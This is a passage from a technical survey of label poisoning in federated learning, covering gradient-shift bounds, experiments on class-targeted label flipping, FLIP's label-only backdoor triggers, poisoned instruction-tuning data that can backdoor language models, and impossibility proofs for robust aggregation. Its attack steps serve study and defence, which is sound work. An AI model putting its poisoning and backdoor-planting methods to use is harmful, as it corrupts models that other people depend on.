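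Peng and colleagues checked the assumption for softmax regression on MNIST under static flipping. The variance of the poisoned worker's gradients and the largest variance among the honest workers both stayed bounded in all three data splits. They did not report these variances for the neural networks or for dynamic flipping.

Static flipping changes every label, but this doesn't always produce the noisiest messages. A worker might have many near-identical sevens and a model that already recognises them with near certainty. If all the labels are wrong, the single-example gradients are long but almost equal, so their variance is close to zero. If half are wrong, each gradient is randomly either almost zero or of length $1.41\,\|a\|$, and the variance is about $0.5\,\|a\|^2$. This is within the theoretical limit, but a worker with partly corrupted labels may send noisier messages than the experiment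 suggests.

### Regression with unbounded labels

The softmax bound relies on the label being one of $K$ classes. In least-squares regression, the label is a number and the loss is $\tfrac12(x^\top a - b)^2$. Its gradient is $(x^\top a - b)\,a$, so changing the label from $b$ to $\tilde b$ moves the gradient by $|b - \tilde b|\,\|a\|$. If labels can be arbitrarily large, so can the shift, and no finite $A$ exists.

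For example, let ten workers fit a single number $x$, with $a = 1$ for every example. The nine honest workers have labels of 2, so their gradients are $x - 2$ and their best model is $x = 2$. The poisoned worker uses the label $\tilde b$ throughout. Under plain averaging, training settles at

$$x = \frac{9 \cdot 2 + \tilde b}{10}.$$

A label of 982 moves the final model to 100. The attacker can choose a label that moves it to any other target, and can set that label before training begins. This also works for models with more parameters if the worker's feature vectors span the whole parameter space.

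In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for personalised federated learning, where each user keeps a local model and a penalty pulls it towards a shared global model. With linear regression and a penalty on the squared distance between the local and global models, one user can steer the global model to any target with a single data point. The features of that point are the sum of the other users' gradients at the target, and its label makes the attacker's local model settle where its pull on the global model cancels those gradients. With $N$ users, the norm of the features grows in proportion to $N$ and the label in proportion to $N^2$. The attacker chooses the features as well as the label, so this is not strictly label poisoning, and Farhadkhani and colleagues note that basic outlier detection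 could flag such a point. The attacker can avoid unusually large features by using about $N^2$ points of ordinary size instead.

A server or training program that rejects labels outside a plausible range limits the shift caused by wrong labels, but this does not give a finite $A$ for every model. If one worker's examples have $a = 1$ and another's have $a = 2$, their gradients are $x - b_1$ and $4x - 2b_2$, and the gap between them grows with $x$ even if both workers are honest. For least squares, both $A$ and $\xi$ are finite only if the model stays within a limited region or all workers' features have the same second moments.

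### Features on different scales

In softmax regression the shift is proportional to the feature norm. If pixels range from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, a wrong label moves the gradient by about 3,400 instead of 13. When all workers use the same scale, honest gradients grow by the same factor, so the comparison with $\xi$ is unaffected. But if only the poisoned worker has large features, for instance because its scanner exports raw values and the others export scaled ones, $A$ can far exceed $\xi$ even though the attacker has changed only labels. The conclusion that $A = O(\xi)$ assumes that this does not happen.

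For features with negative values, Peng and colleagues suggest a shift that makes them all non-negative, but this can weaken the bound considerably. Suppose there are 784 features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, all between $-3$ and 3. A typical example has norm 28, but adding 3 to every feature gives an average feature vector of norm 84. Here it is better to leave the features unshifted and use the limit of $\sqrt2\,\|a\|$ on each single-example gradient, which holds whatever the features' signs.

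### Deep networks

In a deep network, changing a label still moves the loss gradient with respect to the class scores by exactly $\sqrt2$, because the probabilities cancel. This change then passes back through the network to the parameters, and the weights determine how much it grows or shrinks. The last layer's gradient shifts by $\sqrt2\,\|h\|$, where $h$ is the output of the layer before it. Training changes $h$, whereas the features in softmax regression are fixed.

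No single $A$ can therefore cover every possible set of weights. In a network with one hidden layer, ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero) and no bias terms, doubling all the weights doubles the shift from a wrong label, and the doubling can be repeated indefinitely. A finite limit on the shift requires the weights to stay bounded during training, which is plausible in practice but not part of the softmax proof.

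Peng and colleagues (2026) extend to deep learning the conclusion that $A$ and $\xi$ can have the same order, but they don't prove it for that setting. The measurements on the perceptron and the convolutional network support it for those two models. The convolutional network has only two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, so its results are weak evidence about much larger models.

### Many local steps

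Peng and colleagues analyze workers that send one momentum vector per round. In federated averaging, a worker takes many local steps before it sends anything to the server, so the effect of wrong labels can build up.

For softmax regression, the distance between models trained on correct and wrong labels grows at most linearly with the number of steps. Suppose the same worker trains twice from the same starting model, once with correct labels and once with wrong ones, drawing the same examples in the same order. Because the loss is convex, a gradient step using the same labels for both models never moves them farther apart if the step size $\gamma$ is small enough. The difference in labels adds at most $\gamma\sqrt2\,\|a\|$ to the distance per step, where $\|a\|$ is the norm of the example's features. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and a feature norm of 9, the two returned models are at most about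 13 apart after 100 steps.

The training loss of a deep network is not convex, so the gap itself can grow from step to step. If gradients change by at most $L$ times the distance between two models, the worst-case gap after 100 steps is 170 times the shift from one step when $\gamma L = 0.01$, and about 138,000 times when $\gamma L = 0.1$. Real training may stay far below these worst cases, but a limit on one gradient guarantees little about the model returned after many steps.

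If workers train until their local loss stops falling, a fixed bound can fail even for simple classifiers. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that in personalised logistic regression, a user with enough suitable examples can bring its local model arbitrarily close to any chosen model. Wrong labels alone are enough, because the user can draw ordinary features at random and label them with the probabilities the chosen model assigns. The number of examples needed may be very large, especially if the chosen model has large weights. They therefore generated 2,000 artificial images near the boundaries between classes for their MNIST experiment, so the experiment again goes beyond label poisoning.

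The user's message then depends on the penalty. With a squared-distance penalty, the message is proportional to the gap between the local and global models, so it can be any vector. With a penalty $\lambda\|\rho - \theta\|$ on the plain distance between the global model $\rho$ and the local model $\theta$, the message has length at most $\lambda$, whatever labels the user trained on.

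## How much damage label poisoning does in trained models

Label poisoning can look harmless on one measure and severe on another. An attacker may want a model that is worse at everything, or one that makes a specific mistake but otherwise works, and these goals need different measures. Overall accuracy is the share of all test examples the model classifies correctly. Class recall is the same share within one true class, such as the fraction of dog images the model calls dogs. With ten equally common classes, a model that fails on every dog image loses at most ten percentage points of overall accuracy. If the attacker has planted a trigger, the relevant measure is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

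### Losing one class

In an early demonstration from 2020, Tolpegin and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing in ten classes) at random among 50 workers. In each of 200 rounds, the server drew five workers, each made one pass over its data, and the server took the plain average of the five resulting models. When the poisoned workers relabelled all their CIFAR-10 dog images as cats, dog recall fell as follows.

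| Poisoned workers | Fall in dog recall (points) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

With 40% of workers poisoned, the model no longer recognised any dogs, yet overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Losing 69.2 points of recall in one of ten classes should lower accuracy by 6.9 points. Gains elsewhere offset about three of those points, probably in the cat class, since the model now predicted "cat" more readily. The runs with 10% poisoned workers show the same pattern, with dog recall falling by 6.1 points, cat recall rising by 3.0, and the other eight classes together changing by 0.17. Accuracy fell by about 0.3 points overall, which an operator could easily mistake for noise.

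The damage grows faster than the poisoned fraction, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose an image is a dog with probability $q$ and a cat otherwise, judging by its pixels alone. If a fraction $\delta$ of workers call their dogs cats, the share of "dog" labels on such images drops to $q(1-\delta)$. A model that has learned these shares answers "dog" only if

$$q > \frac{1}{2(1-\delta)}.$$

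The threshold is 0.56 at $\delta = 0.1$, 0.71 at 0.3 and 0.83 at 0.4, so the model misclassifies increasingly clear images of dogs as more workers are poisoned. The calculation doesn't explain the complete collapse at 40%, because the model should still classify an unmistakable dog correctly until half the workers are poisoned.

Across six source-target pairs, Tolpegin and colleagues found no reliable link between how often the clean model confused two classes and how well the attack worked. The clean model mistook 200 test dogs for cats but only 16 aeroplanes for birds. Yet relabelling aeroplanes as birds on 40% of the workers cut aeroplane recall by 73 points, slightly more than dog recall fell when dogs were relabelled as cats.

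### When the poisoned workers take part

When poisoned workers took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and ended up about as good as one trained without them, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed 50 to 100 extra rounds. When they took part only from round 75 onwards, source-class recall swung sharply from round to round, depending on how many of them the server had just selected.

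The workers drawn in the last round therefore strongly affect the finished model. Final dog recall was 57.5% when that round included at least one poisoned worker and 73.1% when it included none. For coats relabelled as shirts on Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%. With five poisoned workers among 50 and five drawn per round, about 42% of rounds include at least one. A single poisoned worker supplies a fifth of that round's average, twice the poisoned share of the whole population. Much of the harm thus depends on chance, and a server could probably avoid some of it by averaging the models from the last several rounds.

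An attacker can also raise the chance that poisoned workers are drawn for training. Google's keyboard app trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so an attacker can keep phones plugged in while other people are using theirs. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by giving poisoned workers a 60% to 90% chance of filling each place in the draw. When at least 10% of all workers were poisoned, source-class recall could fall by more than 20 points. Below 10%, the extra availability made little difference because there were too few poisoned workers to fill the places.

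### Very small poisoned fractions

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that attackers cannot control fractions like these in large systems. Attacks in the research literature often assume control of up to 25% of the workers. For a keyboard app with about a billion installations, that means 250 million phones, and even their ceiling of 0.1% for data poisoning means a million. An attacker who had broken into that many phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or faking clicks on advertisements. An insider at the company behind the app might control that many phones, but would probably control the server too. The argument is convincing for phones but hardly applies to ten hospitals that train a model together, where one hospital with bad labels is already 10% of the workers.

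Their attacks target overall accuracy, and their experiments use many more workers than Tolpegin and colleagues did. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters grouped by writer, and Purchase contains shopping records in 100 classes. The server used plain averaging. In the table, "data" means data poisoning by 0.1% of the workers, and "model" means model poisoning by 0.01%.

| Dataset | Workers | Drawn per round | Accuracy, no attack | Data | Model |
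|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST row should be read with caution because the paper is inconsistent about that dataset. Elsewhere in it, Shejwalkar and colleagues report losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, which reverses the order of the two attacks.

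Data poisoning does little here mainly because the server rarely draws a poisoned worker. Only 34 of the 34,000 workers are poisoned, and the server draws 50 per round, so about one round in twenty includes any. Tolpegin and colleagues' models recovered quickly between bad rounds, so a gap this long gives the model plenty of time to recover.

The table understates the difference between the two attacks, because each figure is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. In model poisoning against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies the message by an enormous number such as $10^{20}$, and the first such message ruins the model for the rest of training. If the attacker controls 0.01% of workers and 50 workers are drawn per round, one of these messages arrives about every 200 rounds, and FEMNIST training lasts 500. Most runs would therefore end with a ruined model, but the table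 reports the best accuracy from before the message arrived. Wrong labels have no comparable effect, because they can change a message only by a limited amount and later rounds can undo the change.

The data-poisoning column probably overstates the damage wrong labels do on their own. Each poisoned worker held between 20,000 and 50,000 examples, most of them noisy copies with flipped labels, while an honest worker had about 20 on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that capping the size of each worker's dataset is an effective defence against this kind of attack.

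They also tested 50 organisations that all take part in every round, each training on data from many users. Poisoned users had no effect on accuracy, even under plain averaging, whether they were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. In their example of a concentrated attack, 50 poisoned users fill one of the 50 organisations, so the poisoned fraction is 2%, well below the 10% in the hospital example.

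### Label flipping and protocol-breaking attacks

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), is a broader benchmark, covering 15 attacks and 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with both i.i.d. and Dirichlet splits. In one training method, 50 workers each sent an update after a single local pass. In the other, 20 workers, four of them adversarial, trained for several passes before sending one. The table gives overall accuracy, averaged over the defences, splits and training methods.

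| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Label flipping | 91.5% | 70.1% |
| Mimic: copy one honest worker's message | 93.7% | 65.5% |
| ALIE: shift messages slightly, within the honest spread | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| Gaussian: send random noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Sign flipping: reverse the update | 57.9% | 54.2% |

Label flipping lowers accuracy by 3.6 points on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, while sign flipping lowers it by 37.2 and 17.0. But workers that can send any message don't always do more damage. ALIE does no more harm than label flipping on CIFAR-10, and Mimic does less on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues attribute ALIE's weak effect on CIFAR-10 to poor tuning of the size of its shift.

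The comparison is also somewhat unfair to label flipping. Zhang and colleagues used a targeted version that aims at particular classes, while the other attacks in the table try to stop the model from learning. By default, their data poisoning alters only 20 of the 64 images in each batch, so a poisoned worker still trains mostly on correct data. An attacker who flipped every label to reduce overall accuracy might do more damage than this row suggests.

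Label flipping still did poorly at its own goal in the benchmark. The model assigned the attacker's label to 26.6% of the attacked test images on MNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-10. Some of these would be ordinary mistakes, since a clean model with 71% accuracy also confuses classes. BadNets, an attack that stamps a trigger on training images and relabels them, succeeded on 74.2% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. Overall accuracy under BadNets was 69.7%, almost the same as under label flipping, so accuracy alone would not show which attack had mostly worked.

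All these figures are averages over defences, some of which handle data poisoning well. They describe a typical protected system, and an unprotected one could do worse.

### Image generators

Accuracy can't measure harm to the generators of Shah and Ghosh, which produce images of a requested class instead of labels. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the workers relabel images of a source class $s$ as a target class $t$ with probability $p$, and give those images weight $r$. Let $P_s$ and $P_t$ be the true distributions of images in the two classes, and $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ the shares of the classes in the data. In their model, a request for class $t$ now draws from the mixture

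$$\tilde P_t = (1-\beta)P_t + \beta P_s, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha p r\,\Pi_s}{\Pi_t + \alpha p r\,\Pi_s}.$$

Plain label flipping has $r = 1$. If five of 50 workers relabel all their 3s as 2s, and both digits are equally common, then $\beta = 0.1/1.1 \approx 0.09$. About one in eleven requests for a 2 would produce a 3.

Shah and Ghosh measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they move apart. For small $\beta$ they prove

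$$\mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,\tilde P_t) \approx \mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,P_t) - \beta\,\chi^2, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,\tilde P_t) \approx \tfrac12\beta^2\,\chi^2,$$

where $\chi^2$ is another measure of the difference between the two true classes. The first formula describes the damage: the generator's 2s become more like 3s in proportion to $\beta$. The second describes how far the generator has moved from genuine 2s, which someone checking its output might try to detect. This deviation has no term proportional to $\beta$, because the images that become more likely and those that become less likely cancel out to first order. An attacker who halves $\beta$ therefore gives up half the damage but leaves only a quarter of the deviation.

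The experiments support this only loosely. Shah and Ghosh trained with 50 workers on FEMNIST, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and report an approximately linear fall in the damage measure and an approximately quadratic rise in the deviation. But under plain label flipping on FEMNIST, the first five poisoned workers raised the deviation from 0.38 to 39.87. It reached 82.09 with all 50 poisoned, and a quadratic curve through that point would give only about 2.7 with five. The damage measure did not improve for the attacker until more than ten workers were poisoned. With few poisoned workers, there was therefore a visible deviation but no damage, the opposite of the prediction.

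The measured divergences are also too large for a generator that draws from the mixture. Such a generator's divergence from the true class could not exceed $\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$, because $\tilde P_t$ is at least $(1-\beta)P_t$ everywhere. That limit is 0.10 with five poisoned workers and 0.69 with 50, but the measured values are more than a hundred times as large. Either the generator learned something other than the mixture, or the estimator, which relies on distances between image features, greatly exaggerates the divergence. The formulas are correct for a mixture, but these runs don't show that trained generators follow them.

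A separate measurement, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), better supports the idea that the attack is hard to notice. FID compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better. With all 50 workers poisoned and the relabelled images weighted five times, FID rose only from 28.4 to 30.1 over all FEMNIST classes, but from 31.7 to 89.4 for the target class. Averaging over many classes hides the damage to one, as it did in the classifiers of Tolpegin and colleagues.

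### Language models trained on corrupted answers

Companies adapt language models with instruction tuning, which trains them on requests paired with good answers. According to *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), federated tuning is attractive because collecting these examples in one place is expensive and privacy rules often restrict it. The answer serves as the label, so a worker can follow the protocol exactly and still teach the model wrong answers.

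Features and labels are harder to separate in language models than in image classification. A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so a corrupted word in an answer is a wrong label at its own position and part of the input for the words after it. Changing the answer also changes some of the features, so the fixed shift that each wrong label causes in softmax regression doesn't apply to the answer as a whole.

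Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FedLNS*, trained small GPT-, BERT- and LLaMA-style models from scratch with 200 workers, under 40% manipulation of the training targets. The results therefore concern federated language modelling more broadly, not fine-tuning. For all three architectures, on both i.i.d. and heterogeneous data, their defence gave lower perplexity (better prediction of unseen text) than the strongest of six alternatives. The choice of defence therefore affects the outcome under heavy corruption, but a ranking of defences does not show how much an undefended model loses, or what happens at poisoned fractions well below 40%.

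*ProtegoFed* (2026) describes a route that needs no malicious worker. An attacker slips poisoned examples into the tuning data that honest organisations collect from the public, and training on them can give the model a backdoor. The arguments about the cost of breaking into phones don't apply here, since one person could contribute text to many organisations. But an attacker who supplies whole examples can choose the request as well as the answer, which goes beyond label poisoning.

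### Planting a trigger with labels alone

In these experiments, wrong labels from a small share of workers have little effect on overall accuracy, but a larger share can destroy accuracy on a single class. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that corrupted labels alone can also plant a trigger, which seems harder because the model has to learn a pattern that appears in none of its training images. The paper's attack, FLIP, prepares the labels in three steps.

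1. The attacker trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, using images that contain the trigger and carry the target label, and saves the model at many points during training.
2. Starting from a saved point $\theta_k$, the attacker compares two training steps. One uses the trigger images and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the clean versions of those images with adjustable labels and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce $\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2 / \|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2$, and repeats this from other saved points.
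3. The adjusted labels are mixtures of classes. The attacker picks the $m$ images whose mixture most strongly favours a wrong class, and gives each of them that class as its label.

Both steps in the second stage start from the same model, so the attacker searches for wrong labels whose combined gradient resembles that of a backdoor attack. One wrong label can move the gradient in only a few directions, but hundreds on well-chosen images can imitate the effect of a pattern that none of the images contains.

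Jha and colleagues attacked a ResNet-32, a standard image network, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The attack aimed to make the network classify trucks as deer when the image contained a trigger. One trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image, and another changed three pixels.

| Labels changed | Overall accuracy (wave) | Success (wave) | Success (three pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
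| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 92.3% | 12.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.1% | 54.9% | 6.0% |
| 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 87.2% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% | 99.4% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% | 99.8% | 29.9% |

Changing 1% of the labels made the wave trigger work on 87% of trucks and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Label poisoning is therefore effective for planting triggers, at least ones like this. The three-pixel pattern was much harder to plant.

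The choice of images matters more than the number of wrong labels. Planting the trigger took about ten times as many label changes when the attacker relabelled random trucks as deer, or picked the images whose pixels most resembled the trigger, as it did with the attack's own selection. The attacker does not need to know the exact network. Labels designed for a ResNet-32 gave 98% success on a ResNet-18 with 1,500 changes, and 40% when the victim retrained only the last layer of a large vision transformer. Knowing less of the training data weakened the attack more than designing the labels for a different network.

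Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the wave attack with 1,500 changed labels and again got 99.7% success. They also tested three other class pairs, with success between 94% and 99%. Where the attack made the model classify dogs as cats, part of the success rate is ordinary confusion, since a model trained on clean labels makes the same mistake 6% of the time. A different trigger, a small checkered patch, reached only 32.4%, compared with 99.9% in the original paper. The two results don't conflict, because Dey and Islam put the patch in one corner, while Jha and colleagues used all four.

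All of this training took place on one machine, and the attacker could pick labels from the entire dataset. Part of the result should carry over to distributed learning, because if every worker holds the same number of examples and sends its full gradient, the plain average equals the gradient on the pooled data. The same wrong labels then have the same effect whichever workers hold them. However, the attacker must control the workers that hold the right images. Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels in the truck attack were on trucks. If CIFAR-10 is shuffled among 50 workers, each holds about 100 trucks, so the attacker would need at least 13 workers, or 26%, to change that many truck labels.

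Even then, the attacker could choose only from a random quarter of the truck images, and FLIP depends on choosing the right images to relabel. Random draws of workers, several local passes per round, and robust aggregators could weaken the attack further. Heterogeneous data could help it, because a single worker that held all the truck images could choose from all of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple label flipping planted a backdoor in federated models despite strong defences. That attack used rare, unusual images, which the attacker may have to add to the training data, so it does not show what a worker can do by relabelling only the images it already has.

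## Why the server cannot tell poisoned messages from honest ones

The server can identify which worker sent each vector, and it can keep the vectors from all earlier rounds. Peng and colleagues assume that it has no information about which workers are honest or how many there are. They prove that, under this assumption, any method of combining the vectors leaves, for some datasets, an error that further training does not remove.

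### Identity-invariant algorithms

The proof covers algorithms whose output does not depend on which workers are honest and which are poisoned. Peng and colleagues call such algorithms identity-invariant. If the data on all the workers stays fixed, wrong labels included, and only the list of which workers count as honest changes, an identity-invariant algorithm produces the same model.

The mean, the trimmed mean, FABA and centred clipping all pass this test because they do not take membership as an input. FABA may drop worker 10 for sending an unusual vector, but it would drop the same vector if worker 10 were honest. A server that scores workers on their past behaviour also passes, since it calculates the scores from messages. Peng and colleagues conclude that all practical algorithms are identity-invariant, and that the definition excludes only "omniscient" ones that are given the membership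 in advance. This is right for a server that has only the messages, but outside evidence, such as a small set of correctly labelled examples, could help a server distinguish cases in which the messages are identical.

Karimireddy and colleagues earlier proved a lower bound for a narrower class of algorithms, those that give the same result even if someone shuffles the messages among the workers in every round. Such algorithms cannot follow one worker over time. Their bound does not apply to worker momentum, because each message contains some of the worker's own history, but the bound of Peng and colleagues still applies.

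### Two worlds with the same messages

The proof describes two situations that produce identical messages but call for different models. Take ten workers, one of them poisoned, so $\delta = 0.1$. Every example has label 1 or label 2, and the loss depends only on the label:

$$f(x;k) = \frac{(1-\delta)\,c}{\sqrt2}\,[x]_k + \frac L2\|x\|^2, \qquad c = \min\{A,\xi\}.$$

Here $[x]_k$ is the $k$-th parameter of the model. Training on label 1 decreases the first parameter, and training on label 2 decreases the second. The squared term keeps them from decreasing without bound, and $L$ sets the strength of that term. Each worker's examples all have the same label.

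| | Workers 1 to 8 | Worker 9 | Worker 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the data | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| World 1 | Honest | Honest | Poisoned |
| World 2 | Honest | Poisoned | Honest |

In world 1, worker 10 has wrong labels. In world 2, worker 10 has correct labels, and worker 9 has replaced its correct labels with label 1.

1. **The messages agree.** Training starts from the same model in both worlds. Each worker computes its gradient from that model and from the labels in its data, which are also the same, so the server receives the same ten vectors. It combines them in the same way and sends out the same new model. The argument then repeats for the next round, and for every round after it. Momentum changes nothing, because running averages of identical gradients are identical.

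2. **The correct objectives differ.** The honest average covers nine workers with label 1 in world 1. In world 2 it covers eight workers with label 1 and one with label 2. With $e_1$ and $e_2$ as the unit vectors for the two parameters, the gradients are

$$\nabla f^{(1)}(x) = \frac{0.9c}{\sqrt2}e_1 + Lx, \qquad \nabla f^{(2)}(x) = \frac{0.8c}{\sqrt2}e_1 + \frac{0.1c}{\sqrt2}e_2 + Lx.$$

3. **The gap is $\delta c$.** The difference between the two gradients is $\frac{0.1c}{\sqrt2}(e_1 - e_2)$, which has length $0.1c$ at every model $x$. For a general poisoned fraction below one half, the length is $\delta c$.

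4. **No model suits both worlds.** A perfect model would have a gradient of zero. At any one model, the lengths of the two gradients must add up to at least the distance between them, $\delta c$. The longer one is therefore at least $\delta c/2$, and its square at least $\delta^2c^2/4$.

5. **Averaging over rounds costs a factor of two.** The model might suit world 1 in some rounds and world 2 in others. Peng and colleagues therefore add the squared gradients from both worlds. The sum is at least $\delta^2c^2/4$ in every round, so its average over $T$ rounds is too, and one of the two worlds must account for at least half of it:

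$$\max_{k\in\{1,2\}}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\nabla f^{(k)}(x^t)\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\delta^2\min\{A^2,\xi^2\}}{8}.$$

If $c = 10$, the two gradients are 1 apart and the bound on the average squared gradient is 0.125. With three poisoned workers out of ten, the bound is nine times as large, 1.125. The 8 in the bound can be improved to a 4, because two lengths that add up to at least $\delta c$ have squares that add up to at least $\delta^2c^2/2$.

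The smaller of $A$ and $\xi$ appears because the messages must be possible in both worlds. In world 1, the poisoned worker's gradient lies $0.9c$ from the honest average, so the limit $A$ must be at least $0.9c$. In world 2, worker 10 is honest and its gradient lies $0.8c$ from the honest average, so $\xi$ must be at least $0.8c$. A server that knew $\xi$ could detect a poisoned worker whose gradient lay much farther from the honest average than any honest worker's could.

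Peng and colleagues instead keep workers 1 to 9 honest in both worlds and, in world 2, move the odd label from worker 10 to worker 1, so the server receives the same messages in a different order. In the version used here, each worker sends the same message in both worlds. This gives the same gap and also covers rules that treat workers differently based on their identity.

In this example, rules differ only in how much weight they give worker 10's message. The right weight is zero in world 1 and one ninth in world 2. The table shows the length of the true gradient at the model where training settles.

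| Rule | Weight on worker 10 | Error in world 1 | Error in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean or FABA, removing one | 0 | 0 | $0.10c$ |
| Even compromise | 1/18 | $0.05c$ | $0.05c$ |
| Mean | 1/10 | $0.09c$ | $0.01c$ |

The errors in each row add up to $0.10c$, so a rule that lowers the error in one world raises it by the same amount in the other. The rule that splits the error equally meets the improved bound exactly, but a server could find the weight for that rule only by knowing the construction in advance.

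### Why head counts and longer training do not help

The trimmed mean and FABA take the number of workers to guard against as an input. Even the exact number of poisoned workers doesn't let the server tell whether worker 10 is poisoned or is an honest worker with unusual data, because that number is one in both worlds.

Running more rounds does not help either, because the server receives the same messages in both worlds in every round. Momentum and larger batches do not help because they average out sampling noise, and the gradients in the construction have none. Even if each worker sent a complete description of its local loss function, the server would receive the same ten functions in both worlds.

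The argument depends on honest workers being able to have different gradients. If $\xi = 0$, all honest workers have the same gradient at every model. World 2 is then impossible, because worker 10 can't be honest and have a different gradient from eight other honest workers. The server can use the gradient that most workers share.

Robust aggregation only works if the poisoned workers are a minority. If five workers send one vector and five send another, either group could be the honest one, even though the workers within each group agree perfectly. Peng and colleagues use this kind of example to show that once half the workers are poisoned, no aggregator can guarantee an error proportional to the spread of the honest messages.

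### Redundancy among honest workers

In *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, Gupta and Vaidya (2020) studied when a server can find an exact minimum of the honest workers' total loss if up to $b$ of the $W$ workers are Byzantine. They credit Su and Vaidya (2016) with showing that this is impossible in general because the server does not know which workers are Byzantine.

For convex, differentiable losses, the server can provably find the honest workers' best model exactly if and only if the honest losses satisfy a redundancy condition, which requires any $W - 2b$ honest workers to have exactly the same best models as all the honest workers together. With ten workers and $b = 1$, this must hold for any eight honest workers. World 2 violates the condition because the eight honest workers with label 1 have a best model that lies $0.1c/L$ from the best model of all nine.

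The server can look for $W - b$ workers whose data agree on a model, since at least that many are honest. But up to $b$ of the workers it finds may be bad, so only $W - 2b$ of them are guaranteed to be honest. If those honest workers' data are enough to determine the answer, the bad workers in the group can't change it.

Gupta and Vaidya turn this into an algorithm. The server collects every worker's full loss function, then searches for a model $x$ and a group of $W - b$ workers such that $x$ minimises the total loss of every subgroup of $W - 2b$. With ten workers and $b = 1$, the server has only 45 subgroups of eight to check. With 100 workers and $b = 10$, it has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ subgroups of 80, so the algorithm is mainly a proof that recovery is possible. They also describe a gradient-clipping method that needs less computation but further assumptions.

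Honest workers can be redundant even when their data differ. Suppose nine honest workers fit a single number $x$ by least squares. Some have examples with feature 1 and label 2, and the others have examples with feature 2 and label 4. Their gradients are $x - 2$ and $4x - 8$. The difference between these is unbounded, so no finite $\xi$ exists, but both are zero at $x = 2$. If a poisoned tenth worker has labels that are best fit by $x = 5$, the server can still detect that nine workers agree on 2. Recovery therefore depends on whether the honest workers agree at the solution, while $\xi$ measures their disagreement across all values of $x$.

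This condition is hard to meet in ordinary classification because it requires a single model that is the best possible for every honest worker's own data. A worker that holds only sevens does best with a model that always answers "7", which is useless to the others. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) describes redundancy as easy to achieve when all workers' data are alike, which is close to the case $\xi = 0$. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) notes that noise can break redundancy even in systems designed to have it, and proposes aiming for an approximate answer instead.

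The approximate version allows the best models of such groups to be up to $\epsilon$ apart. According to *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for a deterministic algorithm to get within about $\epsilon$ of a true minimum. In world 2, $\epsilon$ is $0.1c/L$, which is also the distance between the best models of the two worlds.

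If the losses are never negative, Gupta and Vaidya can give a limited guarantee even without redundancy. The server picks the group of $W - b$ workers whose total loss can be made smallest, and returns the model that minimizes it. If nine of ten workers are honest, the combined loss of at least eight of them is then no greater than the lowest total loss that all nine could reach. The model may have a high loss on the ninth worker's data, and that worker is likely to be the one with unusual data.

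These results are for Byzantine workers, so the algorithms also work against label poisoning. The proof that redundancy is necessary does not automatically apply, because it lets bad workers report any convex loss function. Wrong labels may not be able to produce the function the proof needs, so less redundancy might be enough against label poisoning alone.

### Honest workers that share one distribution

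Redundancy is a condition on the loss functions. Related papers assume that honest workers draw their data from the same source, and they study how much data the server needs to identify the other workers.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, considered a server that wants to learn a distribution $p$ over a finite set, such as the words people type after "good". Each worker supplies a batch of $J$ samples. Honest workers draw from distributions within a distance $\eta$ of $p$, and a fraction $\delta$ of workers may supply anything, after seeing the honest batches. Qiao and Valiant prove that no algorithm can guarantee, with probability above one half, an error smaller than

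$$2\eta + \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2J}},$$

even with infinitely many workers. For $\delta$ below 1/900, they give an algorithm that matches this up to a constant factor.

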